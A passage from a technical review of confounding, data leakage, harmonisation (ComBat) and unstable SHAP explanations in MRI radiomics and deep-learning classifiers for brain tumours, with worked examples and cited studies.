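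The model's AUC is 0.50 within each hospital. It labels every patient in hospital A "lymphoma", including the 20 who have glioblastoma. If a third hospital had the same scanner as hospital A, but only one in ten of its masses were lymphomas, the model would classify 10% of its patients correctly.

Unlike a noisy feature, the background brightness would have an ICC of 1 if every patient were scanned again in the same hospital, so a team that discarded unrepeatable features would keep it. Adding thousands more patients from the same two hospitals would only make the estimate of 0.80 more precise.

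Many confounded features also carry real information. Suppose ADC has the averages and spreads that Geng and colleagues reported, with their high-grade gliomas standing in for glioblastoma, but hospital B's scanner reads 0.15 × 10⁻³ mm²/s too high. The AUC is 0.85 within each hospital but 0.91 in the pooled data, because most of the glioblastomas come from hospital B. If hospital A's scanner read too high instead, the pooled AUC would be 0.73, and confounding would hide part of a real difference.

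### Scanners and protocols

A scanner can confound a classifier only if it affects the feature and is also associated with the tumour type. There is strong evidence that scanners affect features. *The Stability of Oncologic MRI Radiomic Features*, by Scalco, Rizzo and Mastropietro, describes a phantom study in which only 4.6% to 15.6% of features showed excellent agreement between scanners with the same settings. Agreement was better between a 1.5-tesla and a 3-tesla machine from one manufacturer than between two 1.5-tesla machines from different manufacturers. Yu and colleagues found that many features can differ even between two machines of the same model.

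Scanner and tumour type can become linked through the way researchers collect patients. Lymphoma is rare, so a hospital may have to search many years of records to find enough cases, while it can find plenty of glioblastomas in a single recent year. A larger share of the lymphoma scans would then come from older machines and protocols, even within one hospital.

*Development of a Machine Learning Classifier Based on Radiomic Features* describes a classifier for distinguishing glioblastoma from solitary metastasis. The researchers used only scans from one scanner model with one set of parameters, so differences between scanner models can't explain the result. This restriction limited the number of patients, and the study can't show whether the features work on other machines.

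### Age, tumour size, steroids and biopsy

The patients can also differ in ways that have little to do with the tumour's tissue. In Liang and colleagues' training group, the lymphoma patients were on average 13 years older than the glioma patients. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of 12 years, a feature that tracked age perfectly would have an AUC of 0.78.

Brain scans contain a lot of information about age and sex. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, estimated the age of healthy adults from MRI with an average error of about six years, and separated men from women with an AUC of 0.92. A deep network given a scan of the whole head could therefore use a patient's age even if no one enters it. A feature computed only inside the tumour has fewer ways to reflect age.

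Unlike the scanner, age can be a legitimate clue. If lymphoma patients are also older than glioma patients at another hospital, a model that relies on age will still work there. But if the model's explanation includes a texture feature that merely reflects age, a doctor will mistake a fact about the patient for a fact about the tumour. The same applies to texture features that reflect tumour size.

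Steroid treatment can be a confounder because doctors try to avoid steroids before a biopsy for suspected lymphoma but may give them at once to a patient with suspected glioblastoma and severe swelling. Steroids reduce enhancement, so if more of the glioblastoma patients had them before the scan, strong enhancement would appear to favour lymphoma even if the two tumour types enhanced equally without steroids. Han and colleagues prevented this by including only patients who had not taken steroids.

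Requiring a tissue diagnosis can also distort the data set. Steroids can make a lymphoma biopsy inconclusive, so a study that accepts only confirmed cases will tend to lose lymphoma patients who took steroids but keep glioblastoma patients who did. Doctors may also treat a patient with known lung cancer without a brain biopsy if several metastases look typical on the scan, so the confirmed metastases in a data set may be unusually hard to recognise.

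### Predicting the hospital from the scan

Researchers can test directly for site differences by training a model to predict the hospital instead of the disease. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports such a test on people with and without Parkinson's disease. Deep networks identified the correct site from T1-weighted scans 85% of the time, both before and after the researchers harmonised image brightness.

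The networks also reached 54% using only maps of how each brain's shape differed from a template. Brightness settings can't explain that result. The scanners may have distorted the images differently, or the sites may have recruited different kinds of people, so site prediction may reflect differences between patients as well as between scanners.

The same kind of test works for radiomic features. *The impact of harmonization on radiomic features in Parkinson's disease* reports that features of brain regions in healthy people depended on the site. After harmonisation, LASSO found no features that distinguished the sites. This is encouraging, but LASSO could miss a pattern that depends on a combination of features.

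Two studies found similar evidence for brain tumours. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) trained six deep networks to name tumour types, then tested whether their internal representations also revealed which of two public collections a tumour image came from. Predictions from these representations were 82% to 86% accurate, compared with 71% for always naming the larger collection. *NeuroRAD-FM* (Bhattacharya, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) found that representations of glioma scans from three US hospitals clustered by hospital. Training that gave more weight to groups on which the model performed poorly reduced this clustering.

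These results show that site information is available, but they don't show that a tumour classifier uses it. If hospitals A and B each had 50 lymphomas and 50 glioblastomas, the background brightness would still identify the hospital every time but would not help identify the tumour.

### Where the images in a popular public collection come from

The Brain Tumor MRI Dataset on Kaggle, a website for sharing data, is one of the most widely used collections for training brain tumour classifiers. Earlier releases had 7,023 images and the current one has 7,216, with labels of glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. Its compiler merged three older collections, known as Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. Asare traced the images by comparing each one with the originals:

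| Label | Figshare | SARTAJ | Br35H | No match found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 580 | 132 | 59 | 1,029 |
| Meningioma | 794 | 259 | 109 | 638 |
| Pituitary tumour | 746 | 217 | 15 | 822 |
| No tumour | 0 | 196 | 1,620 | 0 |

This is a more extreme version of the two-hospital example. Br35H supplied 89% of the images without a tumour but only 3% of those with one. A rule that labelled every Br35H image "no tumour" and every other image "tumour" would have a balanced accuracy of 93% without using any anatomy.

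Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, showed that properties of the image files can predict whether a scan is labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". A simple model trained on properties such as file size, pixel dimensions and compression settings reached a balanced accuracy of 95.9% on the official test images. The best of their nine neural networks, which analysed the images themselves, reached 98.9%.

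Images from different sources also differ in framing, sharpness and brightness, and a network can detect those differences even though it never received the file properties. A high score on this task could therefore come from recognising tumours, sources, or both.

### Slices from the same patient

The Figshare collection contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 per patient. Neighbouring slices show the same head and nearly the same view of the tumour. Asare traced 305 of the official test images in the current release to Figshare, and 296 of those (97%) came from patients who also had slices in the training folder. Vangala and colleagues found that the figure was 95.5% in the earlier release. Neither could check the remaining test images, because images from the other sources have no patient identifiers.

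Some test images are also near-copies of training images. Asare found such a copy for 36% of the test images, and Vangala and colleagues, who required a closer match, found one for 29%.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how patient overlap between training and test sets affects accuracy. They trained four networks on the original Figshare images using two kinds of split, with the same number of test images of each tumour type in both. Balanced accuracy was 92.5% to 94.6% when each patient's slices stayed on one side of the split, and 96.7% to 98.2% when slices from the same patient appeared on both sides. ResNet50's average error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8% with the overlap.

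The networks may have recognised individual patients or used other things that slices of one scan share, such as the scanner and the tumour's position. In a follow-up experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test images fixed and compared training on other slices from the test patients with training on slices from different patients with the same tumour type. Training on the test patients' own slices raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 percentage points, but only one of the four results was statistically convincing after correction for multiple tests.

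### What accuracies near 99% mean

Published accuracies on the Kaggle collection often approach 99%. In *Advanced Brain Tumor Classification in MR Images*, for example, Soylu (2025) reports 98.73% on the 7,023 images and credits the best model with "exceptional generalization capabilities". But if the training and test images share sources and patients, such a score doesn't measure how well the model would generalise to a new hospital, or even to new patients in the same one.

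Removing near-copies doesn't solve the problem. When Vangala and colleagues left them out of the test set, average balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points, so near-copies were not inflating the result. But this doesn't show that the collection is sound, because the remaining test images still came from the same sources and often from the same patients.

Asare also removed every test image known to share a patient with the training folder, and accuracy fell from 94.5–95.6% to 90.3–91.7%. Part of that drop may come from a change in the mix of images. The filter removed nearly all the Figshare images, on which the networks scored 98% or more, so a larger share of the remaining images came from SARTAJ, on which they scored 80% to 85%. SARTAJ is also known to contain incorrect labels.

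Asare's results for one network, EfficientNetV2-M, suggest that an image's source dataset may have influenced how the network classified it. The network misclassified 38 of the 487 test images from Br35H. It recognised every image without a tumour, so all 38 errors were among the 96 Br35H images labelled as tumours. It classified only 60% of those correctly, compared with 99.7% of the Figshare images. However, it labelled only about 23 tumour images in the whole test set as "no tumour", so confusing the source with the absence of a tumour can't explain all 38 errors. Wrong labels or difficult images may explain others.

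A separately published collection is not necessarily independent. Asare tested the six networks on BDNeuro-MRI, a set of 5,941 images described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 72% were near-copies of images in the Kaggle collection. On 1,675 images that were not near-copies, the networks' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. The network that scored 77.6% here had scored 95.4% on the official test and had been the best of the six on the validation images.

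### Heat maps from the same collection

Many papers on this collection include heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the label. Asare compared several kinds of heat map with expert outlines of the tumour in 165 test images. For the most accurate combination of network and method, the hottest point was inside the tumour in only 26% of images. Three of the networks had 33% to 42% of the heat in the outer tenth of the image, which is mostly background.

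Vangala and colleagues likewise found that about 28% of the attribution was outside the brain. The share was almost the same whether or not a test image had a near-copy in the training folder, which suggests that the networks had not simply memorised the copies.

Heat maps that highlight areas outside the brain are consistent with a network responding to the source of an image, but they are weak evidence by themselves because some have a coarse grid and can miss a small tumour that the network did use. The tumours in Asare's comparison covered only 1.6% of the image on average.

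A heat map centred on the tumour wouldn't rule out confounding either. The scanner affects the brightness and sharpness of the tumour as well as the background, so a network could base its prediction on the tumour and still be responding to the scanner. A few well-chosen heat maps are therefore weak evidence that an accuracy near 99% reflects the disease.

### How ComBat works

The most common statistical remedy is ComBat, which researchers first developed for genetic data. It works on the computed features instead of the images. For each feature, it assumes that a patient's value y has the form

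y = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, x is a known characteristic of the patient, such as tumour type, and β is its effect. The hospital contributes a shift γ and a scaling factor δ, and ε is the remaining variation between patients. ComBat estimates γ and δ for every feature in every hospital. It usually steadies these estimates by pooling information across features, which helps when a hospital has few patients. It then calculates a corrected value:

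corrected y = α + βx + (y − α − βx − γ) / δ

If a team leaves out x, ComBat treats any difference between the hospitals' averages as a scanner effect. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical scanners and the ADC values from Geng and colleagues. The average ADC is 0.81 in A and 0.95 in B, only because B has more glioblastomas. ComBat would remove this difference by raising every reading in A and lowering those in B. This shift alone would cut the pooled AUC from 0.85 to 0.73.

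If the team includes tumour type as x, ComBat in effect compares lymphomas with lymphomas and glioblastomas with glioblastomas. It finds no difference between the hospitals, so it does not change the readings. If hospital B's scanner did read 0.15 too high, ComBat could remove that shift and keep the difference between the tumours.

But the tumour type of a new patient is unknown. Suppose ComBat has estimated that hospital B has no shift but a scaling factor of 1.2. For a patient with an ADC of 0.88, the corrected value is 0.86 if x is lymphoma and 0.90 if x is glioblastoma. A cut-off of 0.88 would give the right label in both cases, because the correction used the patient's tumour type. Researchers who harmonise their test patients this way will overestimate how well the classifier works.

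### Gains and failures of harmonisation

Nieto and colleagues tested these problems on real brain scans. In one experiment, they combined two collections of scans from healthy adults, with most of the women from one and most of the men from the other. A model separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.97 without harmonisation, but 0.70 after ComBat was applied without the sex labels. When every site had equal numbers of women and men, the AUC was about 0.92 with or without ComBat.

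ComBat failed even more clearly when the task was to predict age. When each of four sites had a different age range, the average error was 6.2 years without harmonisation and 15.9 years after ComBat was applied without the patients' ages. ComBat had removed so much information that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Including the true ages in ComBat cut the error to about 4 years, but that required knowing the test patients' ages.

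Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize, a method that avoids using the true label. It corrects each new patient's data several times, treating a different label as correct each time, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. In simulated data where only the site differed between the classes, an ordinary model reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%. PrettYharmonize lowered this to 52% to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

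When the sites had different age ranges, PrettYharmonize predicted age with an average error of 4.1 years. The error was 6.3 years, no better than without harmonisation, when every site had the same age range. The improvement in the first case may therefore come partly from knowing the site, which narrows down a person's age but would not help a doctor in a new hospital.

ComBat removes scanner differences when the same people are scanned on each machine. Li, Ammari and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Preprocessing and Harmonization Methods on the Removal of Scanner Effects*, scanned six volunteers at 1.5 and 3 tesla within 40 minutes. They also used pairs of scans from 20 patients with brain tumours, but measured only healthy white matter. After ComBat, almost none of the 92 features differed significantly between the two field strengths.

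This result offers limited reassurance. ComBat makes the averages and spreads match by design, so a test for remaining differences in the same scans is easy to pass. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that each person's two values agree. Li and colleagues corrected each type of tissue separately, which was possible because they knew which tissue they had outlined. Doing the same for tumours would mean correcting lymphomas and glioblastomas separately, which again requires the diagnosis.

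Li and colleagues also tried six methods that rescale image brightness before computing features. These made the images from the two scanners look more alike but did not noticeably reduce the number of features that differed. Resampling the images to the same voxel size helped in some cases. In one volunteer whose scans differed only in the field of view, it cut the share of differing features from 32% to 6%.

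There is some evidence that harmonisation helps in patients with brain tumours. *Radiomics-Based Detection of Radionecrosis Using Harmonized Multiparametric MRI* reports that it improved a classifier in a multicentre trial, but that classifier distinguished growing tumour from tissue killed by radiotherapy rather than identifying the tumour type. Yu, Yuan and colleagues' gain for glioblastoma and lymphoma came from a correction that used the diagnoses.

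A hospital can estimate the scanner shift without needing a diagnosis by scanning travelling volunteers, whose scans don't depend on its mix of tumours. But the estimate may not fully apply to tumours, because a scanner can affect enhancing or watery tissue differently from healthy brain.

### Checks that can expose confounding

Researchers can calculate a feature's AUC separately in each hospital. In the two-hospital example, the AUC for background brightness falls from 0.80 in the pooled data to 0.50 in each hospital. With 80 patients of one type and 20 of the other, the 95% confidence interval around 0.50 would run from about 0.36 to 0.64, which excludes the pooled value. This check controls for differences between hospitals but not for a new scanner installed halfway through the study.

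To test the finished model, a team can train it on every hospital except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. A model trained only in hospital A could not learn from the background brightness, which is the same for all its patients. But holding out hospitals will not expose a confounder that is related to the diagnosis in the same way at every hospital. If lymphoma patients are older in every hospital, a feature that correlates with age can still help the model identify lymphoma in the hospital left out.

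A **negative control** is a measurement that should contain no information about the tumour type. If it separates the types, something other than the tumour differs between the groups. Air around the head, file properties and healthy white matter far from the tumour can all be negative controls. If white-matter brightness separates the types with an AUC of 0.80, the same AUC for tumour brightness is no evidence that the tumours differ.

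Asare hid the brain and left only the background. The tumour networks then scored 26% to 40%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four labels. But simple models trained on such background images reached 84% to 88%. The background therefore contained a lot of information about the label, although the tumour networks seemed to use little of it. Some of that information could be anatomical, because the outline of the hidden brain still shows the direction and level of the slice.

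When Li and Oluwadare hid the tumour, their networks still identified its type with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 93%, compared with 33% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the networks relied on the scanner or the patient, because the rest of the image can show swelling and displaced brain, and the slice's level in the head is a strong clue to a pituitary tumour. A good negative control has to exclude these clues as well as the tumour.

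Matching makes the groups alike in a suspected confounder. Taking 20 lymphomas and 20 glioblastomas from each of the two hospitals would reduce the accuracy of the background feature to 50%, but it would discard 120 of the 200 patients. Researchers can also match on age, as Eisenhut and colleagues did.

Matching on tumour size tests whether a texture feature adds information beyond volume. If glioblastomas really are larger in most hospitals, though, matching may understate how well the classifier works in practice. Researchers can also match only on recorded variables, so if the data set doesn't include steroid treatment, they can't rule it out as the reason one group enhances more strongly.

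## Why feature rankings such as SHAP can mislead

A measurement can't justify a model's label unless the model used it, even if the measurement is repeatable, reflects the tumour and separates the tumour types in other hospitals. Researchers usually check whether the model used a measurement with SHAP, which divides the model's output among its features. Each feature's share can change when a team retrains the model or chooses another version of SHAP, even if every prediction stays the same.

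### How SHAP divides a model's output

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one patient and a baseline, usually the model's average output for a background group of patients.

Suppose a model's average predicted probability of lymphoma is 0.30 in the background group. For one patient, the prediction is 0.50 given only the low ADC, 0.40 given only the uniform enhancement, and 0.80 given both. ADC adds 0.20 if it comes first (0.50 − 0.30) and 0.40 if it comes second (0.80 − 0.40), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Uniform enhancement adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

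With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the patient's values for those features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in expected output when it is added to the features before it, taken over all orders. Twenty features have more than a million sets, so software uses shortcuts or random samples.

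SHAP's formula doesn't include the true diagnosis, so it explains a wrong prediction as completely as a correct one. Severn, Suresh and colleagues (2022) make the same point about their own glioma model in *A Pipeline for the Implementation and Visualization of Explainable Machine Learning*, where they say that SHAP can explain only the model, not the natural process the model is meant to capture.

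The baseline also matters. For a model that adds up weighted features, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a simple form of one common version of SHAP:

SHAP value = weight × (patient's value − background average)

The SHAP value for the same patient and model can change sign depending on the background group. Suppose a model's lymphoma score falls by 10 for each rise of 1 × 10⁻³ mm²/s in ADC. If the background group is Geng and colleagues' whole cohort, with an average ADC of 0.89, the opening case's reading of 0.80 has a SHAP value of +0.9 and counts towards lymphoma. If the group contains only their lymphomas, which averaged 0.76, the value is −0.4 and counts against lymphoma.

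Researchers usually rank features for a whole group by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all patients. The top feature in such a ranking may not be the main reason for a particular patient's label. In Severn and colleagues' model, one FLAIR feature was the most important for some patients but not overall.

### Two copies of the same feature

Radiomic features often carry nearly the same information. Suppose the mean ADC and the 10th-percentile ADC are identical after rescaling, with an average of zero across patients and a value of 2 for one particular patient. Three models each score patients by a weighted sum of the two features, but the weights differ between models. A higher score favours glioblastoma.

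| Weights for mean and 10th percentile | Score | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in a missing feature. The interventional version uses values from the background group, regardless of the known features' values. Each feature's SHAP value is then its weight times 2, as in Chen and colleagues' formula.

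Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown features using only values that fit the known ones. Here, each ADC feature determines the other, so whichever is added first raises the expected score from 0 to 2, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 1, whatever the weights.

All three models give every patient the same score, so accuracy tests cannot show which is better. But an interventional explanation would attribute the score to the mean ADC in the first model and to the 10th percentile in the second. Weights with opposite signs, as in the earlier example with mean and median ADC, make the explanations differ even more. Weights of 3 and −2 also produce a score of 2, but the interventional values are 6 and −4.

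Conditional SHAP looks more stable in this example only because the two features are exact copies. If their correlation is 0.95 and both follow bell curves, the conditional values are 1.05 and 0.95 for the first model and 0.95 and 1.05 for the second. The ranking still reverses, although the difference between the features is much smaller than with interventional SHAP.

### Choosing between the two versions

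Chen and colleagues describe the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data from 25,535 people. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit because the model did not include it, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model used.

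They then tested which version was more useful for two purposes. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, which makes sense because that version credits only features the model uses. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had used only one of them.

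A doctor who asks why a model labelled a mass as lymphoma needs the interventional version of SHAP, because a faithful explanation includes only features the model used. A researcher looking for measurements that differ between lymphoma and glioblastoma may prefer the conditional version. Both explanations should be labelled with the version used.

Both versions of SHAP have drawbacks. The interventional version can give the model combinations of feature values that no patient could have, such as a mean ADC of 0.6 with a 10th percentile of 1.1. If 90% of the voxels are at least 1.1, the mean can't be as low as 0.6. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output for it may mean very little.

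The conditional version requires researchers to estimate how every feature depends on the others. Even if all the features follow bell curves, 100 features require estimates of 5,050 variances and covariances, often from fewer than 200 patients. Exact calculation also becomes far slower as the number of features grows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems as measures of importance.

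Many papers report only that they used "SHAP", without specifying the version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that KernelSHAP, which works with any model, is interventional by default. TreeSHAP, which is designed for decision trees, has an interventional version and one that estimates missing values from the tree's own branches. These two versions give different results when features are correlated. The background group can also affect the result. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, which applies both KernelSHAP and conditional Shapley values to brain MRI measurements, identifies the group's size as the most influential setting.

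Switching to another attribution method doesn't solve the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three rankings of glioblastoma features

*How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (Sodonougbo, Schnieders and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with two standard statistical tests in 705 patients with glioblastoma, drawn from three public cohorts of 36, 309 and 360. The study concerns how long patients survived, not tumour type, but it used the same kinds of MRI features and the same software as many classifiers. Each patient had 463 features, including radiomic features, the tumour's position, age and sex.

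The team split patients at the median of each feature and used a log-rank test to compare survival in the two halves. They also used Cox regression to estimate how the risk of death changed as a feature increased. They ran both analyses on one feature at a time and corrected for the number of tests. For SHAP, they trained a boosted-tree model on all the features to predict survival in days, then took the 20 features with the largest average SHAP values.

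| Method | Features considered | Features selected | Selected features that were image-level brightness statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank test | 223 | 99 | 17 |
| Cox regression | 230 | 72 | 15 |
| SHAP | 463 | 20 | 2 |

Only five features appeared in all three selections:

- the patient's age
- a T2 texture feature of the zone around the tumour
- the number of separate pieces in the outline of that zone
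- the maximum brightness of the T2 image
- the same maximum in a version with different brightness normalisation

The last two are technical statistics that PyRadiomics reports alongside its radiomic features. They are maximum intensities that aren't restricted to tumour voxels, so the brightest point could lie outside the tumour. Sodonougbo and colleagues suggest that they may reflect the cohort, scanner, protocol or patient, and treat them as an informal negative control. All three methods selected them, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that a feature describes the tumour. Teams can keep such statistics out of the rankings by deleting them before training, as Namdar and colleagues did.

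Five of SHAP's top 20 features were among the 51 that the two survival tests had in common. A random 20 of the 463 features would include about two of those 51, so SHAP did better than chance, but not by much. The cut-off of 20 was also arbitrary, because the SHAP values declined smoothly. With cut-offs of 10, 30 and 50, all three methods would have shared 2, 8 and 9 features respectively.

The results were more consistent in other ways. Eleven of SHAP's top 20 features also passed the log-rank test, and ten passed Cox regression. The researchers grouped features that differed only in filtering or normalisation into families. At least two methods selected 24 of these families, and the direction of the effect agreed in all 24. Some of the disagreement arose because the methods were applied to different sets of features. For example, a filter removed two texture families before Cox regression,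 although nearly all their versions passed the log-rank test.

A feature's effect can be hard to put into words even when its direction is consistent. In the zone around the tumour, greater variance in grey level was associated with longer survival, but greater entropy, another measure of variety, was associated with shorter survival. A doctor might call both "heterogeneity", and the two explanations would then contradict each other.

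Sodonougbo and colleagues list several limitations:

- An earlier analysis had already chosen the radiomic features for their link with survival, using some of the same patients. This probably made the associations look stronger.
- The team pooled the three cohorts, so the study doesn't show whether any feature works in each one.
- The analyses did not adjust for cohort, treatment or tumour volume. The team also did not check whether each feature's effect on risk stayed constant over time, as Cox regression assumes.
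- The boosted-tree model treated the last follow-up of 151 patients with no recorded death as the day they died. The two survival tests handled these patients correctly.
- The model's predictions were wrong by 244 days on average, in a disease with a median survival of about 15 months. Even that error is optimistic, because some training steps used the test patients.

A model this inaccurate gives little reason to treat its top features as biological findings. A tumour-type classifier would avoid the follow-up problem but could still rely on image brightness and have many correlated features.

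### How far rankings change after retraining

The clearest direct tests of SHAP's stability come from outside medical imaging. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested models that use 47 features to predict how goods travel. It retrained each type of model with 20 random seeds, which control chance choices during training, and compared all 190 pairs of SHAP rankings.

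For the top five features, the average Jaccard index was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for neural networks. Two top-five lists that share three features score 0.43, so two neural networks typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

Across all 47 features, a linear model gave the most stable rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The tree models scored 0.76 to 0.79, mainly because many unimportant features kept changing rank. A single stability score may therefore not show whether the important features changed.

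*An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* reports much more stable results for diabetes. The order of the top five features barely changed across five cross-validation folds, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.92 in one data set and 0.88 in another. Glucose and body mass index always came first and second. However, any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three-quarters of their patients, and a few clinical measurements are easier to rank consistently than hundreds of similar texture features.

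When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can simultaneously match each model, stay the same after retraining and always put one feature above the other. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, and retraining can reverse the order of two strongly correlated features up to half the time. SHAP still calculates the correct values for each model.

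The type of model affects how credit is divided between near-duplicate features. In Caraker and colleagues' formula for idealised boosted trees, the feature that the model happens to use first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.95, that is about ten times as much. LASSO can leave the second feature out entirely. Severn and colleagues also found a difference between models when they predicted IDH mutation from T2 and FLAIR images in 204 glioma patients. Boosted trees relied heavily on a few features, while elastic net regression spread the credit over many.

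Radiomics teams usually discard most features before they calculate SHAP values, and this step can be unstable too. Namdar et al. randomly dropped one feature from each pair with a correlation above 0.95, so chance determined which of the two could appear in an explanation. *Explainable MRI radiomics identifies a PTEN-associated imaging phenotype in adult gliomas* selected an average of 50 of 3,669 features in each of five folds to predict a gene mutation. The selected sets overlapped little between folds, with an average Jaccard index of 0.25, although one skewness feature appeared in all five.

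Demircioğlu (2022), in *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model*, found the same pattern in 14 radiomics data sets, three of them from brain MRI. About 58% of the alternative models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Their selected features had an average similarity of 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical choices, but an average correlation of 0.71. Different models had often selected different features that carried related information.

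Feature selection can be stable even in a small radiomics study if one feature clearly outperforms the others. In *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, a study of a hormone disorder usually caused by a pituitary tumour, one texture feature was selected in 49 of 50 folds, while the next most frequent was selected in 32.

Rankings can also change when the same model is applied to different patients. In *Beyond Gate Weights* (2026), a study of kidney tumours, three attribution methods ranked the same texture feature first in the original hospital's data. When the researchers shuffled each feature in external data and measured how much the AUC fell, a different feature ranked first. Agreement between methods in one group of patients therefore doesn't show that the ranking will hold in another.

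*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found more agreement between cohorts. A memory and thinking test was the top feature in both, but the order of the less important features differed.

Scan noise can change a single patient's explanation even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example with a weight of −10, the opening case's ADC of 0.80 had a SHAP value of +0.9. If ADC on a second scan differs by up to 0.06, which is within ordinary scan noise, the SHAP value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5. Both SHAP values would be calculated correctly, but ADC could go from the main reason for the prediction to a minor one.

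### When SHAP reveals a fault

SHAP can be useful because it explains the model rather than the disease. If the two-hospital classifier from the previous section used the brightness of the air around the head, interventional SHAP would rank that feature first. A developer would then know that the model's high accuracy came from the scanner. In a real example, the ranking in Sodonougbo and colleagues' study exposed the T2 maxima as suspicious.

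This works only if the feature's name reveals the problem. In the earlier example where hospital B's scanner read ADC too high, SHAP would correctly show that the model used ADC, and "low ADC" would look like a sensible reason to predict lymphoma.

Conditional SHAP can help look for hidden confounders because it can assign importance to a variable the model never used. A team could add the hospital as an extra variable and check whether SHAP assigns it any importance. But this would show only that the hospital is related to features in the model, which could also happen if one hospital treats more lymphomas. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such relationships.

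### Adding up correlated features

Many conflicts between rankings disappear when researchers treat near-duplicate features as a group. In the duplicate-feature example, the interventional values add up to 2 for all three models, and also for the model with values of 6 and −4. "ADC raised the score by 2" is therefore a stable explanation, even though the credit for each ADC feature varies between models. Researchers have to add the values before removing the minus signs, because otherwise 6 and −4 would give 10 instead of 2.

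Grouping also stops a large family of similar features from looking unimportant. If ten nearly identical ADC features each contribute 0.2 and the enhancement ratio contributes 1.0, a ranking of individual features puts the enhancement ratio first, even though the ADC features together contribute 2.0.

Evidence from meningioma MRI supports this approach. *Topological feature-driven TabPFN model for prediction of enlarged hemorrhage and edema* describes models that predict complications after surgery. The individual ADC features selected often changed between folds, but the same families were selected repeatedly. The average Jaccard index for families was 0.59 for ADC, compared with 0.40 for T2 and 0.23 for contrast-enhanced T1. The study tested feature selection, so it doesn't directly show that grouped SHAP values would be equally stable.

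A more formal method uses Owen values, which divide credit first between groups and then within each group. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies them to regions of brain tumour images and reports that the heat maps focus on the tumour, whereas ordinary SHAP spread credit across the brain. But a more focused map isn't necessarily more faithful, because the model may have used areas outside the tumour.

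Grouping features by name can hide what they measure. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* describes a lung cancer model in which three of the four features were strongly correlated with tumour volume, and volume alone predicted survival as well as the full model. Adding up those three features' SHAP values under the label "texture" would give a stable but misleading explanation. Grouping features by their measured correlations would reveal the link with volume, but not whether a low average ADC came from dense cells or from little dead tissue inside the tumour outline.

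### Showing uncertainty in the ranks

Researchers can report that a feature probably ranks between second and sixth, instead of simply ranking it third. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) presents a method for calculating such intervals and tests it on bicycle rental data. One analysis calculates the intervals from SHAP values for 50 or 1,000 observations, and another from 10 or 40 models trained on different samples.

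For the model with weights of 1 and 0, explaining predictions for more patients would make it more certain that mean ADC ranks above the 10th percentile of ADC. That ranking is correct for this model, but retraining could produce the model with weights of 0 and 1, which reverses the order. An interval based only on explaining more patients would not account for this change.

Intervals can become too wide to be useful when there are many features. With 463 features, there are 106,953 pairs to compare. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that standard corrections for so many comparisons make real differences much harder to detect.

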